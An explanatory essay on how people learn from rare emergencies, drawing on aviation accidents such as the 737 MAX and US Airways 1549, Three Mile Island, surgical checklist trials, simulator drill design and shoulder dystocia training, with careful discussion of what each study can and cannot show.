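Hospital doctors have long discussed deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences. One of the doctors involved presents the case, colleagues question the decisions, and a senior doctor usually identifies what to do differently. The meetings are normally closed, so the lesson tends to stay within the department.

Doctors don't always use morbidity and mortality conferences to talk about mistakes. *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pierluissi et al., 2003) covers 332 cases that observers recorded at conferences in four American teaching hospitals. An error had harmed the patient in 42% of the surgery cases and 18% of the internal medicine cases. Many of the other internal medicine cases were presented because the disease was interesting.

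Elaine Bromiley's death reached a much wider audience because her husband chose to publicise it. He allowed the review to circulate and took part in a training film that reconstructs the operation. Anaesthetists around the world have since watched the film. This publicity depended on the fact that he was unusually determined and happened to know how airlines handle accidents.

Firefighters rely more on stories. In a staff ride, a practice borrowed from the military, they visit the scene of a past fatality and work through each decision using only the information the crew had at the time. Fire Engineering's *Learning the Lessons* recommends a virtual version that follows the crew's route and shows the hydrants and the building. It claims this would have "drastic preventive effects", but supports the claim with reasoning about memory, not measurements. Some officers also teach from their own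 mistakes. The International Association of Wildland Fire (IAWF, 2014) describes a senior firefighter telling a refresher class about an error he had made while supervising a division.

### How much people learn from others' failures

The most detailed evidence comes from heart surgery. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino followed 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009 as they took up a new technique, bypass surgery on a beating heart. Across 6,516 operations, they counted each death in hospital as a failure and every other outcome as a success. They estimated how the next patient's chance of dying related to the past successes and failures of the surgeon and of other surgeons at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

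Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that the next patient would die, while each death among a colleague's patients was associated with about 3.5% lower odds. Surgeons improved by about 0.7% with each successful operation of their own, and their colleagues' successes made no detectable difference. (These percentages are converted from the coefficients that KC et al. report.) KC et al. suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on bad decisions, and so look for lessons only in other people's failures.

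The result about colleagues is less certain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. KC and coauthors also couldn't observe what the surgeons knew about one another's cases. A surgeon whose patients were getting sicker in ways the records didn't capture would appear to get worse after failures, although the recorded risks showed no sign that patients were getting sicker.

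Deaths at other hospitals had no significant effect on a surgeon's results. KC and colleagues treat this as a check that they hadn't picked up an industry-wide trend. The result also gives no sign that surgeons learned from other hospitals' deaths, as a profession needs its members to do if each hospital sees an emergency once in a decade. Deaths in this study weren't that rare, since about 3% of patients died, or roughly three per surgeon.

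The results of a later study of more than 300 heart surgeons in California partly conflict with this. Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that the surgeons improved as their own failures accumulated, up to a point, and then got worse. The turning point came later for those with elite training or certified expertise. KC and colleagues had looked for a curve and found no turning point within their data. The difference may be partly because the Californian study covered bypass surgery generally, whereas the Massachusetts surgeons were learning something new.

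Neither study could control which failures people heard about. Joung, Hesketh and Neal (2006) did control this in *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance*, a study of 59 experienced firefighters who were training to command incidents. One group studied cases in which commanders made errors with severe consequences, and the other studied the same incidents with the errors and consequences removed. The researchers found only "some support" for the idea that the error stories taught more. Fire services use such stories all the time, but this evidence for them is modest, and a test soon after training can't show what a commander will remember at a fire years later.

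Stories about errors may also teach too narrow a lesson. *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training* describes three experiments by Neal, Godley and colleagues on whether trainees learn a general rule from such incidents or remember the individual examples. They found a mixture of both. Trainees who were told about the kinds of conditions in which a rule fails fixated on those conditions and became worse at spotting other exceptions.

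Successes seem worth discussing too, at least one's own. In *After-event reviews*, soldiers who reviewed both their failures and successes after each day of navigation exercises improved more than those who reviewed only their failures.

Whole organisations also learn from one another's disasters. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, analysed fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006 and found that mining organisations became better at preventing disasters after their own disasters and after those at other organisations. In a summary from his university, BYU, Madsen advises investigators to spend less effort assigning blame and more finding out exactly what happened. Safer equipment or stricter inspections after a disaster could produce the same pattern without any miner learning anything, so the result is better evidence about mines than about individual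 skill.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents had varied causes had fewer accidents later, especially specialist airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that people tend to repeat the same explanation when a cause recurs, while varied causes make them debate and investigate more deeply.

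### Learning from one event, or none

An organisation that has had only one disaster can't learn from it statistically. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two other ways to learn. People can learn more from the single event by examining each decision in it and collecting interpretations from those who saw it differently. They can also learn from events that almost happened, such as near-collisions, and from imagined ones, as in a simulation.

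Both methods make it easier to be confidently wrong. A vivid story can persuade everyone in an organisation of the same mistaken explanation, and interpreting the same accident again doesn't test that explanation independently. Near misses are also ambiguous. March and colleagues point out that when a pilot avoids a collision, it is evidence both that collisions are a real threat and that pilots can avoid them.

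Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people tend to find near misses reassuring. They asked participants, some of whom worked in the space industry, to judge a manager who made the same decisions in every case but whose spacecraft succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one who failed. In another task, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather, even though everyone was given the same odds of damage.

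After an accident, hindsight makes people judge the decisions that led to it more harshly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. A reviewer who knows how a case ended tends to find an obvious error in it, and the lesson then becomes "don't be careless", which gives a trainee nothing to practise.

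Sometimes a lesson is clear but doesn't reach the people who need it. The British Department of Health's *An Organisation with a Memory* (2000) counted at least 13 patients since 1985 who had died or been left paralysed because staff injected a drug into the spine by mistake. In January 2001, doctors in Nottingham injected vincristine, a cancer drug meant for a vein, into the spine of 18-year-old Wayne Jowett, and he died a month later.

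### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest recent failure to learn from other people's accidents involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The software relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe MCAS.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Bali to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew work out what to do. The captain switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and they landed safely. He recorded disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings in the maintenance log, but not the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight or the switches he had used. Mechanics worked on the faults he had listed. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft,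 met the same problem without knowing any of this, and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

About a week later, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a bad sensor could cause the nose to pitch down and directing pilots to an existing procedure for a tail motor that runs when it shouldn't. The FAA made these instructions mandatory. The bulletin didn't mention MCAS by name, and pilots didn't have to do any simulator practice. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

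On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed just after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. This crew did use the switches from the bulletin. But they had left the engines at take-off thrust, and by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They appear to have switched the electric motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The NTSB later argued that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed their speed, so there is still some disagreement about how much the pilots could have done.

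In a September 2019 report on how Boeing had assessed the design, the NTSB mainly criticised Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it promptly. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement, so its test pilots had one clear symptom to deal with. The accident crews also had a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off when they estimate how pilots will react.

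Pilots can learn from a bulletin which switches to use, but reading it gives them no practice in recognising when to use them while several alarms are going off. Recognition was the difficult part for the surprised pilots in Landman's stall experiment. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, the software compared both sensors, and every pilot had to train for the failure in a simulator before flying it.

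## Writing procedures and checklists

Boeing's bulletin directed 737 MAX pilots to a procedure that begins with a few actions they should already have known by heart. Au, in *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, reproduces the version for earlier 737s:

1. Control column: hold firmly.
2. Autopilot, if engaged: disengage.
3. If the runaway continues, trim cutout switches: cutout.
4. Trim wheel: grasp and hold.

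The first line keeps the aircraft under control while the pilot does the rest. The second deals with a common cause that is easy to remove, an autopilot moving the tail by mistake. The third cuts power to the tail's motor. This also removes the pilots' own electric control of the tail, so it comes after the step that gives nothing up. The fourth is for a tail that keeps moving even then. The wheel turns with the tail, so a pilot can stop the tail by holding the wheel. Most emergency procedures follow the same order, in which people keep control first, then try what is quick and reversible, and only then give something up.

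### What to memorise

The case for memory items is that some emergencies leave no time to read a checklist. In 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA review by Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), reports that one crew member opened the emergency checklists only twice.

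One argument against making pilots memorise emergency steps is that people forget things under stress, though practised hand movements hold up fairly well. Burian and colleagues found no settled answer on which steps pilots should have to memorise, though several airlines and some manufacturers were reducing the number.

Au tested how well pilots remember the memorised steps between proficiency checks. He approached 16 Boeing 737 pilots at an airline's crew base and told them he was studying the aircraft's warning system. He dropped one pilot who guessed the real purpose. Each pilot sat in front of a poster of the cockpit, with the usual handbook available, and talked through how they would handle five failures Au described. On average, the pilots had taken their last check six months earlier.

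The pilots often added steps. Four of the 15 tried to stop the runaway tail by using the electric trim to move it the other way, and one of them said this had worked for him in a real runaway. When both engines failed, some went against the checklist by pushing the thrust levers forward or being willing to let the engines overheat. Two waited three seconds before restarting, a habit from their military flying. The pilots weren't under stress, which should have made recall easier, but they also had no second pilot to correct them.

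Reading a checklist can even be faster overall than working from memory. Au describes an earlier experiment on emergency descents in which crews who read the checklist took longer to finish it but reached a safe altitude sooner. Crews working from memory sometimes forgot the speedbrake, the wing panels that help an aircraft descend quickly.

### Finding the right page

The pilots in Au's test did worst at choosing a checklist. Au described an engine that was banging and running too hot, which called for the "Engine Limit/Surge/Stall" page. Only two of the 15 pilots chose it, one of them after Au let slip the word "surging". Those who worried most about the bangs tended to choose the page for fire and severe damage, and those who worried about the heat chose pages on overheating. Across all five failures in the test, Au counted 23 wrong choices and attributed 20 of them to focusing on a single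 cue.

A pilot who chooses the wrong checklist can still recover by noticing that its steps don't fit the situation. After a failed engine start at the gate, four pilots used the low-oil-pressure checklist, which led them to the checklist for shutting down an engine in flight. Two of them noticed that it made no sense to prepare for a single-engine landing while on the ground, and switched checklists. Another read to the end, skipping whatever didn't apply, to reach the one step he needed.

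Designers try to make it easier for pilots to choose the right checklist. The usual standard is to give a checklist exactly the same title as the alert on the cockpit screen, according to Burian's *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (2014). Many checklists also have a condition statement under the title that briefly describes the problem, so the pilot can confirm the checklist is the right one. Some electronic systems bring up the matching checklist automatically.

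None of this works for a problem that the sensors can't identify, as is often the case with unreliable airspeed. On Air France 447, the screen listed systems that had dropped out, and the pilots had to work out for themselves that the cause was the airspeed. Alarms can also contradict each other. Burian and colleagues describe a Boeing 757 that crashed in 1996 after a blocked pitot tube set off overspeed and stall warnings together. The crew agreed that the backup airspeed display was correct, but never flew by it. Past false alarms make it even harder to decide whether to believe an alarm. Between 1994 and 1999, American aircraft had about 200 false cargo-smoke alarms for every real one.

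### Three Mile Island and procedures without a diagnosis

Nuclear engineers had to face this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Over a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes.

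Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The pressure fell, as it does in a leak, but the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators had learned to fear overfilling that tank, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that mechanical faults started the accident and human errors made it much worse.

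An NRC staff analysis lists the plant's emergency procedures, which had titles such as "Pressurizer System Failure" and "Loss of Reactor Coolant". Such procedures are event-based, meaning that operators must decide what has happened before they can choose one. A valve stuck open on the pressurizer arguably fits both titles. Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even when operators diagnosed the event correctly, the procedures gave them little help if the prescribed equipment was broken or unavailable.

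The replacements are largely symptom-based. At many American plants, operators check six safety functions in a fixed order, starting with whether the chain reaction has stopped and whether the core is being cooled. For each function, they follow a chart of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings to a colour, and if it is red, they go straight to a procedure for restoring that function. The procedures are laid out in two columns, with each action and its expected result on the left and an alternative on the right in case that result doesn't occur.

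A wrong diagnosis does much less harm when a procedure's first actions don't depend on it. With such a procedure, the operators at Three Mile Island could have compared the water's temperature with its pressure, seen that it was close to boiling, and kept the pumps running. They could have done this without knowing about the valve, and looked for it once the core was safe.

Operators still need to diagnose the accident later. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report written after the accident, found the new approach promising in theory but raised the concern that different accidents can show the same symptoms. For example, a broken pipe inside the containment building and a burst tube in a steam generator both drain the reactor, but the burst tube can let radioactive water out of the building, so operators have to isolate that generator. Plants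 therefore kept some event-specific procedures alongside those based on safety functions. The new approach also needs working instruments, and the operators at Fukushima lost many of theirs in 2011 when the tsunami cut off the power.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 carrying 155 people hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The aircraft never climbed above about 3,060 feet. The captain landed it on the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and everyone survived.

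NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) describes how the crew used their checklist. The A320's screen displays the steps for most failures, but the loss of both engines was one of six that required pilots to open the paper handbook. The first officer knew this because he had just finished training on the aircraft. He had the handbook out when the captain asked for it, 17 seconds after the birds hit.

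The checklist was three pages long, in three parts, and Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet. Its reasoning was that aircraft spend most of their time high up, so that is where both engines would most probably fail. The first part ran as follows:

| Line of the checklist | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Turn on engine ignition | The captain had already done this from memory |
| Set thrust levers to idle | They did this about 50 seconds after the bird strike |
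| Fly at 300 knots, so that the airflow spins the engines for a restart | They were too low and slow to reach that speed |
| Decide where to land | The captain ruled out two airports and chose the river |
| Turn on emergency electrical power if needed | They saw that they still had power |
| Notify air traffic control | They did this |
| Reset a flight computer, to restore speed markings on the display | They did this |
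| After 30 seconds without a restart, switch both engines off and wait 30 seconds | The first officer began with the right engine only, because the left still seemed to be giving some power |
| Switch both engines on again | He tried each engine in turn, and neither recovered |
| Check oxygen masks (above 10,000 feet) | They had no time to go further |
| Below 25,000 feet, start the auxiliary power unit and turn off wing anti-ice | The captain had started the unit right after the bird strike |
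| Below 20,000 feet, use air from that unit to try the engines again, one at a time | They did not reach this |

The auxiliary power unit is a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity and compressed air. The captain started it early, which kept the aircraft's electrical power and automatic stall protection working. The NTSB called this step critical, and the crew would not have reached it if they had followed the checklist in its printed order.

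They also never got to the parts on gliding and ditching, which they needed most. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted, because no instrument showed how badly they were damaged. The checklist had become longer in 2005, when Airbus added the ditching steps after crews complained about having to jump between procedures. But Airbus left out the step in the separate ditching checklist for switching off the ground-proximity alerts. Fifteen alerts sounded in the last 300 feet and probably blocked the low-speed warning, which had lower priority. The captain was flying more slowly than he intended, which made it harder to soften the touchdown, and the impact damaged the fuselage.

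The NTSB used a simulator to test whether the crew could have returned to an airport. In 15 usable runs, pilots who knew the engines would fail turned back as soon as they did, and eight runs ended in a successful landing. Investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide, and that attempt failed. A single run is weak evidence, but nearly half the runs without a delay also failed, so the captain's decision to land on the river looks right.

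### Testing a procedure before anyone needs it

Under the ditching procedure, pilots were to touch down with the nose about 11 degrees up and as little downward speed as possible. An FAA test pilot testified at the NTSB's hearing that when the agency reviewed such procedures, it mainly checked whether the aircraft's systems responded properly to each step. Nobody had to show that pilots could carry out the steps. When pilots tried the ditching in a simulator for the NTSB, one of 12 usable attempts met the target for a shallow descent, and an Airbus test pilot flew that one using a special technique.

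A realistic test also has to account for the time available and the phase of flight. Swissair 111 crashed in 1998 about 20 minutes after its crew detected a fire, and the checklist they were using would have taken 20 to 30 minutes. Burian and colleagues cite a smoke checklist that worked in the air but made equipment overheat on the ground, because one step turned off its cooling fans. Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, which drew on pilot interviews, simulator sessions and the checklists themselves, found that checklist developers' expectations often don't match real emergencies.

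Shortening a checklist is only a partial answer, because it can remove reminders the crew needs. For example, a hydraulic failure in cruise may affect the flaps and brakes an hour later, which a busy crew can easily forget. The NTSB preferred to add gates, which are lines that send the reader to another part of the checklist if a condition holds. One might send the crew to the ditching steps if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. Gates should help any reader who tends to follow a written procedure to the end, whether a frightened pilot or a language model. The NTSB also asked for a separate low-altitude checklist for the loss of both engines.

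### Checklists in the operating theatre

The best evidence that emergency checklists help comes from surgery. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) ran a trial with 17 operating-theatre teams from three Boston-area hospitals. The teams included anaesthesia staff, nurses, surgical technologists and someone playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). They went through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the rest.

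PSNet's *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* reports that teams in simulated surgical crises missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% when using checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said they would want one used if they were the patient.

That is a large effect, and it cannot be due to better teams getting the checklists, because the trial compared each team with itself. But the trial measured whether teams carried out recommended steps, which is what a checklist prompts people to do. It could not measure survival, because there were no real patients. The teams also knew a crisis was coming, so they recognised it more easily than usual.

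Researchers can't schedule real crises, so the evidence from hospitals is weaker. Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues surveyed trainee anaesthetists at Stanford after the hospital put emergency manuals in its operating theatres. A little under half had used one in a real crisis, and most of those thought it had helped the team give better care. But a survey can't show whether patients did better as a result.

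### Do checklists make people rigid?

Some experienced practitioners worry, with some reason, that a person with a checklist stops thinking. The NTSB warns that pilots get "stuck" in checklists and carry out steps that don't suit the emergency, citing the restart attempts over New York. One of Au's pilots worked through an in-flight checklist while imagining himself parked at the gate.

Defenders of checklists usually reply that they free attention, because nobody has to remember the steps. On US Airways 1549, the first officer worked through the checklist while the captain flew and looked for somewhere to land. Someone working alone benefits less, because reading the checklist also takes attention. The captain also departed from the checklist twice, by starting the auxiliary power unit early and by using less flap than it prescribed, so having a checklist didn't stop him from thinking.

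Most of the extra steps that pilots improvised in Au's study were useless or harmful, and several came from misunderstanding how the aircraft worked. The surgical teams also did worse when they relied only on their own judgement and memory.

How well crews handle an emergency depends a lot on how well the checklist fits it. Burian and colleagues reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and other abnormal events made to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Twenty-two were "textbook" cases, which generally involved a single fault that pilots practise often and that has a good checklist. Crews handled 19 of these well, but only six of the other 85. Such reports can't give success rates for flying in general, but the gap between the two groups is very wide.

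When no checklist fits an emergency, the crew needs to know enough about the aircraft to judge which steps still make sense. The pilots of Qantas 32 had to do this in 2010, when an engine burst and triggered dozens of checklists.

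## Running simulator drills

Crews practise their procedures in simulator drills. An instructor writes a scenario, briefs the trainees, runs the emergency, discusses it with them afterwards, and runs it again if there is time.

### From scenario to second attempt

Maternity teams often drill for shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's head comes out but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. The baby can run short of oxygen within minutes, yet pulling hard on the head can damage the nerves that run from the neck to the arm.

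The instructor first decides what the trainees should be able to do after the drill. Gent and Kainth (2022), in *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, suggest using surveys, incident reviews and safety reports to find gaps, and then writing a checklist of the steps in the procedure. The checklist determines what the simulator has to do. For shoulder dystocia, it would include calling for help, bending the mother's legs up towards her abdomen, pressing above the pubic bone, and reaching inside to turn the baby or bring out an arm. So the drill needs a doll with movable arms and a model pelvis with room for a hand, but the mannequin doesn't need a pulse.

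In the briefing, the instructor shows the trainees what the equipment can and can't do, including how stiff the doll is, so that they don't wonder about it during the drill. During the run, someone plays the mother while the instructor holds the doll back until the team does something that would free it. The instructor notes when each action happens and mostly stays quiet, because after a hint, the instructor can't tell whether the team would have thought of the step on their own.

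In the debriefing, the instructor asks the trainees what they thought was happening at each point and compares their account with the notes. People can make the same mistake for different reasons. If nobody pressed above the pubic bone, the midwife may have forgotten the step, or may have asked for it without making clear who should do it. In the first case she needs more practice with the steps, and in the second, practice in giving instructions.

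In 2006, Savoldelli and colleagues tested how much debriefing adds to a simulator drill. They put 42 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated crisis, debriefed some of them, and then ran a second crisis. Only the debriefed trainees got better at skills such as teamwork and decision making. Adding a video of their own performance to the debriefing made no clear difference.

Repeating the drill is the easiest stage to drop when time runs short. Gent and Kainth favour mastery learning, in which every trainee practises with feedback until they reach a fixed standard. Some trainees need far more attempts than others, so these sessions are hard to schedule.

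### How realistic the simulator must be

A more expensive simulator isn't always better. A beginner can learn to stitch a wound on a banana skin, but practising a difficult conversation with a patient requires a good actor. Gent and Kainth cite a review in which more realistic simulators cost more and improved clinical performance only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. They also warn that a very realistic simulator can overload beginners or make them overconfident. Realism seems most worth paying for when it reproduces whatever makes the emergency hard.

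Training for smoke in the cockpit often leaves out the hard part, which is working when it's difficult to see. On 20 December 2023, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 hit a bird just after leaving New Orleans, and white smoke filled the cockpit within about five seconds. The first officer couldn't clearly see the captain, and the captain had trouble seeing his instruments. They put on their masks and continued the engine checklist. The smoke cleared when the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, and they landed with nobody hurt.

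American airline pilots don't have to practise for smoke in the cockpit. According to NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the instructor decides whether to include smoke in a drill, and simulates it only by announcing that the cockpit is filling with it. A Southwest captain who had experienced cockpit smoke, and was himself a check pilot, told investigators that discussing stress and adrenaline in a briefing room had not prepared him for it. In May 2026, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop standard, realistic smoke drills for every operator that carries paying passengers. WTOP reports that the FAA hears of smoke in a cockpit almost daily and did not immediately respond to the recommendation.

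The equipment doesn't have to be expensive. The NTSB tried cloudy lenses that fit inside a breathing mask, which it got from a company that supplies firefighters. A few simulators, mostly for business jets, can produce real smoke, but someone has to bypass the simulator's fire alarm first. The NTSB cites no experiment in which crews who trained this way cleared smoke faster. The recommendation still seems sensible, because pilots who have only practised with a clear view of the switches haven't practised finding them in smoke.

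For stall training, the simulated aircraft also has to move like a real one. At a 2010 seminar, United Airlines captain David McKenney said that simulators of the time were good enough for training up to the stall warning, but not for a full stall (Flight Safety Foundation, *Rebuilding Stall Defenses*, 2010).

Airbus had tested whether simulator training carries over to a real aircraft. Four instructor pilots spent three hours practising stall recovery in an A320 simulator, and all of them succeeded. When they took a real A320 to the edge of a stall, one stalled it a second time during the recovery. Some didn't recognise the shaking, called buffet, that can come before a stall at high altitude. Four pilots is a very small sample, but tests in real airliners are unusual, and this one found a specific fault that manufacturers could correct in the simulator.

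Later simulators can reproduce full stalls. Their stall models may not have to copy one aircraft exactly. AVweb reports that 15 professional pilots who trained on new University of Toronto simulations became equally capable of recovering from four different types of full stall.

### Predictable and unpredictable practice

A pilot who knows which emergency is coming doesn't have to recognise it, even in a very good simulator. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that they had practised in training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies appeared in the familiar way. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. Geven attributes this to routine drills, which don't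 give pilots practice in recognising an emergency in its various forms. A pilot could therefore pass a check every six months for years without anyone finding out whether they would recognise a real emergency.

That experiment shows a weakness in ordinary training, but it doesn't show that other training would work better. In 2018, researchers from Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, compared two ways of practising the same failures. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them.

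When one engine on such an aircraft loses power, the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot can counter this with the controls, but only while the air flows over them fast enough. Below about 80 knots with one engine at full power, the controls are too weak. Adding power then makes the roll worse, so the pilot has to keep the speed up or reduce power on the good engine.

Each pilot spent about half an hour on 14 short practice flights. In six, an engine failed around take-off. The other eight were low passes over a runway, four with a failed engine and four with the rudder stuck to one side. For ten of the pilots, the instructor explained each failure and the right response in advance, and they finished one kind of flight before starting the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the instructor explained the failure and the response only after the first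 flight of each pair. Their types of failure alternated, and the timing, the wind and the engine that failed all varied. During practice, this group took longer to work out what was wrong.

Afterwards, every pilot took off from a different airport without knowing what would happen. The right engine gradually dropped to 40% of its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust, but nobody had shown them how to land in this condition.

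| Result of the surprise test | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine when slowing through 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| How easy the failures were to understand, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Three of the pilots whose practice had been predictable responded to the loss of roll control by adding power. That is natural when an aircraft is too slow, but it was exactly the wrong response here.

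Chance alone would produce a gap of nine to two less than once in a hundred such experiments, but with groups this small, the true benefit could be much smaller. The researchers tested the pilots right after a short practice session, without training them to proficiency, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last until a real emergency. Three pilots in the unpredictable group had lost roll control during practice, which may have taught them what to avoid, but the difference remained statistically significant without those three.

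Before the main test, the pilots had also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed reading that drifted steadily lower. The two groups handled it about equally well. So the unpredictable practice seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust works, but there is no sign that it taught them to handle surprises in general. This raises doubts about evidence-based training, which relies on general abilities carrying over to events nobody foresaw. But a test with 20 pilots could easily miss a modest general benefit.

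Surprising people in a simulator is hard, as Luxair found when its pilots told each other about the bomb scenario. McKenney suggested adding signs of a stall to sessions about something else. Hospitals can run unannounced drills in a working ward, but this takes staff away from real patients.

Varied practice also takes a lot of instructors' time, and in Nashville language models now do some of this work for people learning to answer 911 calls. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a system in which a model plays the caller over an ordinary telephone line and can sound panicked, confused or unsure of their English. Over six months, 190 people completed 1,120 sessions. The trainers found that a wider range of callers mattered more than more types of incident, which the developers had first assumed they needed. After each call, the system checks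 what the trainee said against the agency's protocols and produces a debriefing. When the debriefing listed only mistakes, 76% of trainees on the hardest calls finished their sessions, and this rose to 89% once it also mentioned what they had done well. About 28% of the errors that trainees blamed on the system turned out to be their own. Chen and Ma did not measure whether the trainees handled live calls better.

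### Practising alone or with a team

Individual drills suit manual skills performed by one person. For beginners learning to drain fluid from around the heart with a needle, Gent and Kainth recommend leaving out actors who play colleagues, because they would only distract from the procedure. But an anaesthetist practising alone on a plastic airway could not have rehearsed the communication failure in Elaine Bromiley's case, in which nurses could not make themselves heard.

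Teams also make mistakes that no individual drill would reveal. On Colgan Air 3407, the first officer raised the flaps during the stall without the captain asking, against the airline's recovery procedure. The Delft experiment tested pilots alone, and a second pilot might have noticed an error or added another. A reasonable order is to learn the movements alone and then practise them with the people who would be there in a real emergency.

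### Fewer injured babies at Southmead

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. Most rare emergencies happen too seldom for researchers to easily count real outcomes. Shoulder dystocia is an exception. It occurs in about 2% of vaginal births, so a large maternity unit has enough cases to count, though an individual midwife may rarely see one.

Southmead Hospital in Bristol began training all its maternity staff for shoulder dystocia in 2000, using a mannequin. Draycott and colleagues (2008) compared the four years before with the four years from 2001, and Crofts and colleagues (2016) later added a third period:

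| | 1996–99 (before training) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Staff used at least one recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with an injury to the arm's nerves at birth | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |

In the last period, none of these nerve injuries lasted more than a year.

Trained staff might record mild cases that they would once have ignored, which would lower the injury rate among recorded cases without helping any baby. That could explain some of the later improvement, since the number of recorded cases more than doubled. But it can't explain the first drop, because staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.0% of births both before and after the training began. Nerve injuries also fell as a share of all births, from about 15 per 10,000 to about 5.

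Comparing one hospital with its own past can't rule out other causes. Southmead may have changed its staffing, its use of caesareans or its supervision of junior doctors during those years, and an unusually bad period before the training would make any later period look good. The best reason to credit the training is that staff changed their practice in the way it taught, at the same time as the injuries fell.

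Fransen and colleagues (2017) found some support for this in a randomised trial of 24 Dutch maternity units, which were assigned either a day of team training in a simulation centre or no extra training. The odds of an injury from shoulder dystocia were about half as high in the trained units, although this result was barely statistically significant. Complications overall were no less common. Drills for this emergency probably protect babies, but Southmead kept its training going for more than a decade, and a hospital that buys a single day of training may not get the same result.

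### When a drill teaches the wrong response

For many years, airline pilots practised a drill called an approach to stall. They slowed the simulated aircraft until the stall warning sounded, then added power and adjusted the nose to avoid losing height. Examiners marked them on how well they held their altitude. But the correct response is to lower the nose, and an aircraft nearly always loses height when its nose is lowered, so the drill penalised pilots for a side effect of responding correctly.

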